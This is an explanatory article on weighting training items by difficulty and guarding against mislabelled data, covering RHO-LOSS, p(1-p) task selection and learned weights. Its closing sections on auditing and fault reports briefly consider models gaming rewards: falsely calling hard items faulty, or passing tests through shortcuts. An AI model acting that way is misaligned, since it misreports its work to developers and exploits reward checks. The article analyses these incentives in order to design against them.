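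A *tilted loss* weights items in proportion to exp(tℓ), where ℓ is the loss and t is a setting that can be positive or negative. With t = 1, an item at q = 0.01 gets 90 times the weight of one at q = 0.9. With t = −0.7, the relative weights are the same as in the table above. Before choosing t, the developer therefore has to decide whether high loss in the dataset comes mostly from difficult items or from faulty ones.

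Another option is to upweight hard items but only within fixed limits. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-C2*, trained a small model to click on the right part of a screenshot. They ranked the training items by difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied each item's influence by

1 + λ(rank − 0.5),

clipped to a minimum and a maximum. With λ = 1, the hardest item counts 1.5 times and the easiest 0.5 times. Since the multiplier depends on rank, an item with an enormous loss gets no more than any other item at the top of the ranking. If 2% of the items were faulty and filled the top ranks, they would hold about 3% of the weight.

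The model scored 46.4% on a standard test of clicking accuracy, against 44.8% for the next-best method in the comparison. But it also learned to zoom in on small targets, so the score is weak evidence about the multiplier's effect.

### Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

A cap treats all items with the same loss alike. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, use a second model to tell some of them apart. Their method, RHO-LOSS, works as follows:

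1. Set aside part of the data and train a small model on it.
2. Record the small model's loss on every item in the rest of the data.
3. At each training step, draw a large batch, such as 320 items, and compute the main model's current loss on each.
4. Subtract the recorded loss from the current one, and train on the 32 items with the largest difference.

The difference is the *reducible loss*. The small model never trained on these items, so its loss estimates how much loss would remain after learning from other data of the same kind. These four items are invented.

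| Item | Main model's loss | Small model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hard | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Mislabelled | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Ambiguous | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Selecting by loss alone would put the mislabelled item first. Reducible loss puts the hard item first by a wide margin, because the small model predicts its label well. The small model's loss on the mislabelled item is almost as high as the main model's, because nothing in the held-out data supports the wrong label. The ambiguous item has two equally good answers, so the lowest expected loss any model can achieve on it is about 0.69.

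Mindermann and colleagues derived the rule by asking which item would most improve the model's predictions on the held-out data. Computing this directly would mean training on every candidate in turn. Bayes' rule avoids that, because an item helps to predict the held-out labels exactly as much as the held-out labels help to predict the item's own label. The practical method only approximates this result. On handwritten digits, its ranking of items had a correlation of 0.51 with that of a version that needed much more computation.

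The table shows final test accuracy in percent. The third column shows results for selecting the items with the lowest loss under the small model, which avoids errors but doesn't skip items that the main model has already learned.

| Dataset | Random selection | Highest loss | Lowest small-model loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 48 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 60 | 91 |
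| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 85 | 28 | 62 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 43 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 50 | 4 | 43 | 60 |

On CIFAR-10, selecting the examples with the highest loss beat random selection when the labels were clean but collapsed when 10% of them were wrong. The method keeps 10% of each large batch, so at that noise rate mislabeled examples could fill the entire selection.

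Clothing-1M, the most realistic of these tests, has more than a million photographs of clothes from the web, with their original labelling errors. RHO-LOSS reached 69% accuracy after two passes through the data, while random selection needed 30. Across five kinds of network, RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer training steps to match random selection's best accuracy. This figure excludes the computation needed to calculate losses for items that the method then discards. Including that computation and the training of the small model, Mindermann and colleagues estimate that RHO-LOSS needs 2.7 times less computation than random selection.

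RHO-LOSS did less well in a later test on language. *No Train No Gain* (2023) used it to pre-train BERT, a language model, within fixed time budgets, and it did not beat ordinary training. Selecting examples made training take about 5.3 times as long. When the researchers ignored this extra time, RHO-LOSS had a slightly better validation loss (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower score on GLUE, a set of language tests (77.2 against 77.8). The large gains on Clothing-1M therefore may not carry over to other kinds of data. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses which past experiences to learn from again.

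### When the held-out data share the errors

The subtraction removes only errors that the small model can't predict. Suppose annotators consistently labelled one kind of fox "dog" in both the held-out and training data. The small model learns this mislabelling and has a loss of perhaps 0.3 on such a photograph. If the main model hasn't learned it yet and has a loss of 5.0, the reducible loss is 4.7, far above the 1.7 of the hard item. RHO-LOSS would give the wrong labels the highest priority until the main model had learned them.

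The small model for Clothing-1M was trained on a tenth of the same noisy data and was only 62% accurate, so RHO-LOSS can tolerate some errors in the held-out set. Mindermann and colleagues also tested patterned errors on handwritten digits, such as changing the labels on half of the 2s to 5s, and RHO-LOSS still performed well. But they describe adding those errors to the training images, which is an easier case than having them in the held-out images too.

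Selecting items by reducible loss can also pass over sound ones. If the small model has a loss of 1.9 on a hard item and the main model has a loss of 2.0, the reducible loss is only 0.1, although a larger model might learn the item with practice. Items from rare groups are especially likely to be passed over, because the held-out data contain few examples of them. When Mindermann and colleagues made 80 of CIFAR-100's classes rare, RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer images from those classes than random selection did, which is the opposite of what distributionally robust optimisation tries to do. They suggest that a held-out set without the dataset's biases might correct this.

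The second model can be trained on a different dataset. *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection* (2023) replaces it with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. Accuracy fell when CLIP had too little influence on the selection and when it was the only influence. An outside model is less likely to have learned the habits of a particular team of annotators, but it makes its own mistakes.

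### Preferring items of middle difficulty

In reinforcement learning, a developer can avoid most impossible tasks without a second model by favouring problems that the current model sometimes solves. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models by scoring each question p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts the model gets right. Rutherford and colleagues had earlier used the same score for game levels. Before each training step, *LILO* takes four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and keeps the quarter with the highest scores.

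A theorem supports this choice. For a small update, the expected improvement is roughly proportional to the squared size of the gradient. In the basic forms of reinforcement learning, and under some assumptions about how an answer's parts are correlated, this squared size is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the model. An item with a low score can therefore produce little expected improvement, and even a high score doesn't guarantee any. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, removes the dependence on p(1 − p).

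| Training method and data | Times fewer steps to match the original's best accuracy | Final accuracy without the score | Final accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 2.5 | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| PPO, GSM8K | 1.9 | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| VinePPO, MATH | 3.2 | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 3.3 | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 1.5 | 35.5% | 37.1% |

PPO and VinePPO are alternatives to GRPO that estimate an answer's advantage differently. GRPO had the smallest speed-up, as the theorem would suggest, though the model and the data also differed. The extra attempts make each step longer. A PPO step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so training with 2.5 times fewer steps is about twice as fast.

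The score limits the influence of a wrong key that the model rarely matches. One match in eight attempts gives 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.11, compared with 0.25 for four matches. A key that no attempt matches scores zero. But a wrong key that the model matches half the time gets the highest score.

Foster and colleagues acknowledge that a question about the result of a coin toss gets a high score, as the T-maze does. Such questions can take up a growing share of the selection. Suppose a set of 10,000 questions includes 100 pure guesses and 2,000 sound questions with mixed results. The guesses make up about 5% of the candidates. If the model masters all but 100 of the sound questions and can't memorise the answers to the guesses, the guesses make up half. Foster and colleagues ran short of useful questions late in training on GSM8K, when the model passed nearly 95% of the training set, and had to double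 the number of candidates. In another test, a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning barely improved, although many questions still had high scores.

### The hardest sound problems

The main objection to p(1 − p) is that it gives low scores to difficult problems the model could eventually learn. A problem with a 1% pass rate scores 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the maximum, so a method that keeps only the top-scoring quarter of problems will skip it as long as easier ones are available.

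Selection by p(1 − p) can still reach hard problems later in training, but only if progress on easier problems carries over to them. Foster and colleagues' method does tend to select MATH questions with longer solutions as the model improves. However, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that learning some problems can make a model less likely to solve others, and that reinforcement learning tends to improve performance on problems the model could already solve often. The finding concerns this kind of training in general, but selection by p(1 − p) would probably add to the effect.

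Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* why progress on hard questions is slow even without such a rule. At a pass rate of 1%, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Their method gives each question a bounded value based on the model's error rate and its confidence in its attempts. It weights updates by this value and has the model retry the highest-value questions in each batch, which gives a hard question more chances of a first success. They report better results than other reinforcement learning methods on twelve benchmarks. Their most striking result, a rise from 30.6% to 71.5% on MATH-500, is less informative because it compares the trained model with the untrained one.

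Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, favour rare successes more explicitly. Their score for a problem is zero if every attempt fails, and otherwise equals the share of attempts that fail.

| Successes in eight attempts | p(1 − p) | Faro and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

A single success gets the highest score, whether it comes from a hard problem or from an accidental match with a wrong answer key. Wrong keys should be rare, though, because a program generates the problems and checks the answers. The method also averages the score over many problems with the same settings, such as the number of dice in a probability question, so one faulty problem has little effect.

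On the dice questions, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for the best alternative. Most of this gain required altering promising settings to create new ones, in addition to using the score. With the same score but a fixed collection of settings, accuracy was 31.2%, about the same as with random choice. A simpler version of the altering step, without the score to guide it, reached 47.1%. The results therefore support creating new problems at the right difficulty, but they provide little evidence about problems with human-written answer keys.

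### Learning the weights from other data

The rules so far fix the relation between difficulty and weight in advance. Meta-Weight-Net, an earlier method by Shu and colleagues, learns it with a small network that takes an item's loss as input and outputs a weight. At each step, the method makes a trial update of the classifier with the current weights and measures the result on a small, trusted validation set. It then adjusts the weight network so that the trial update would have given a better result. For example, the weight for a loss of about 3 rises if the updates from most items with that loss improve the validation result, and falls if most make it worse.

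The learned weight curve rises with loss when some classes are rare and falls with loss when many labels are wrong. No fixed rule that uses only the loss can do both. In the earlier dataset of dogs and foxes, a trusted set with a few photographs of the rare breed would show that the 20 high-loss items deserve more weight.

A single curve still gives examples from rare groups the same weight as mislabeled examples with the same loss. Shu and colleagues' later method, CMW-Net, therefore learns different curves for classes of different sizes.

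*LiLAW* is much simpler, with only three learned numbers, α, β and δ, for the whole dataset. Let s be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and m the highest probability that it gives to any label. The item's weight is

σ(αs − m) + σ(m − βs) + exp(−(δs − m)²/2),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and α ≥ δ ≥ β ≥ 1. The three terms are meant for easy, hard and intermediate items respectively. After each training batch, the method adjusts the three numbers to reduce the weighted loss on a validation batch, whose labels may contain errors too.

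The formula keeps weights within a narrow range. If the model is certain that a label is wrong, s is close to 0 and m is close to 1. The learned numbers all multiply s, so they have almost no effect, and the weight stays near 1.6. A mastered item, with s and m both close to 1, has a weight between 1 and 2.5. A label that the model firmly rejects therefore counts for between about two-thirds and 1.6 times as much as a mastered item. This protects training against a few extreme errors but can't remove them.

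Unlike Meta-Weight-Net, LiLAW adjusts its parameters by holding the classifier fixed and lowering the weighted validation loss directly, without testing whether training on an item would help. This takes little compute and needs no trusted set, but it gives the method less information about whether an item with high loss is hard or mislabelled. Two items with the same s and m, such as a rare dog and a mislabelled fox, always get the same weight.

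### Auditing before paying

Weighting rules reduce the damage from faulty items but don't identify them. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, a reviewer who checks the model's 974 failures finds 190 of the 200 wrong answer keys, or about one for every five checks. A reviewer who checks 974 random items finds about 19, or one for every 50 checks.

Auditing the failures also makes steep upweighting safer. Suppose the reviewers miss 10% of the wrong keys among the failures and wrongly reject 5% of the sound items. The remaining failures contain 19 wrong keys and about 745 sound items, so the share of wrong keys falls from 19.5% to 2.5%. The reviewers will not see the 10 wrong keys that the model matched, because those items count as passes, so they should also check a sample of the passes.

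A developer who buys items that a baseline model fails should audit before paying. Suppose the price is $100 per item, a sound hard problem costs the writer $60 to produce, and an easy sum with a wrong answer key costs $5. The writer earns $40 on the sound problem and $95 on the faulty one if it isn't caught. If the only penalty is losing the $100, the developer has to audit more than 55% of the items to make honest work more profitable. If the writer also pays $450 for each faulty item the developer finds, auditing just over 10% is enough.

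Under this penalty, reviewers' mistakes cost honest writers money. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound items, an honest writer loses an average of $2.75 per item at that audit rate. The loss rises to $11 if they wrongly reject 20%, which is more likely for problems at the limit of the reviewers' knowledge. The writers of the hardest problems would then have the most reason to stop, so they need a way to appeal.

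### Paying for confirmed fault reports

Solvers often notice faults that reviewers miss, because they have worked through the item. A developer can encourage solvers to report faults by paying for each one that an independent reviewer confirms. But solvers might call hard items faulty, which is also a risk when training models to report impossible tasks.

Suppose a pass and a confirmed report both earn 1, a rejected report loses c, and the solver has a 5% chance of passing the item if it is sound. Reporting then has a higher expected reward than another attempt if the odds of a fault are above 0.05 + c. Of the 974 items the solver usually fails, 190 are faulty and 784 are sound, so the odds of a fault are 0.24. With no penalty, a solver whose only information is that it usually fails these items should report all of them, including the sound ones. A penalty of 0.5 is enough to discourage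 this.

The same penalty stops working as the solver improves. Once the solver fails only 98 sound items along with the 190 mislabelled ones, the odds that a failed item is mislabelled are 1.9 to 1, and reporting every failure again increases the expected reward. A third of the reports would be about sound items. If a reviewer checks each report properly, the false ones only waste time. But if the reviewer can't solve the problem either, a persuasive report may be enough to remove a sound item, and the hardest items are the most likely to be lost this way.

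A developer can reduce this risk by rewarding only specific evidence. For the cookie question, the solver only needs to point out that the problem already gives the number of bags as 14. For a coding task, a solver could supply a program that follows the description but fails the tests, or quote two requirements that contradict each other. "I tried and could not solve it" would earn no reward. Checking such evidence is usually much easier than solving the original problem.

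The reward for reporting a faulty test should also be larger than the reward for passing it. Otherwise, a solver that can pass the test through a shortcut gains nothing by reporting it. Writers should not be rewarded for reporting their own items, since they could plant the faults.

### Where each rule fits

A cap is the easiest protection to add and needs no additional data. It suits a dataset that has a few scattered errors, when slower learning of the hardest items is acceptable. Dropping the items with the highest losses, as DORO does, makes sense only if the developer has reason to think most of them contain errors.

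RHO-LOSS suits large, repetitive web datasets, where discarding a few sound items hardly matters. It is a poor choice if annotators made the same mistakes throughout or if rare groups matter most. Learned weights are better if a trusted validation set includes those groups. Without such a set, a method such as LiLAW works more like a cap.

For reinforcement learning with unaudited keys, weighting problems by p(1 − p) is a reasonable default, since it gives no weight to problems whose keys the model never matches and little weight to those whose keys it rarely matches. It suits problems whose answers are hard to guess. If an audit or a program has established that the keys are right, the developer can favour rare successes more strongly. If the keys are right but the verifier makes random mistakes at a known rate, correcting the rewards is more direct than changing the weights.

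When a reward or payment counts only the items a model fails, even a fairly clean dataset is worth auditing. A developer who can't review every failure can review a random sample before paying, provided the penalty for a confirmed fault is high enough.
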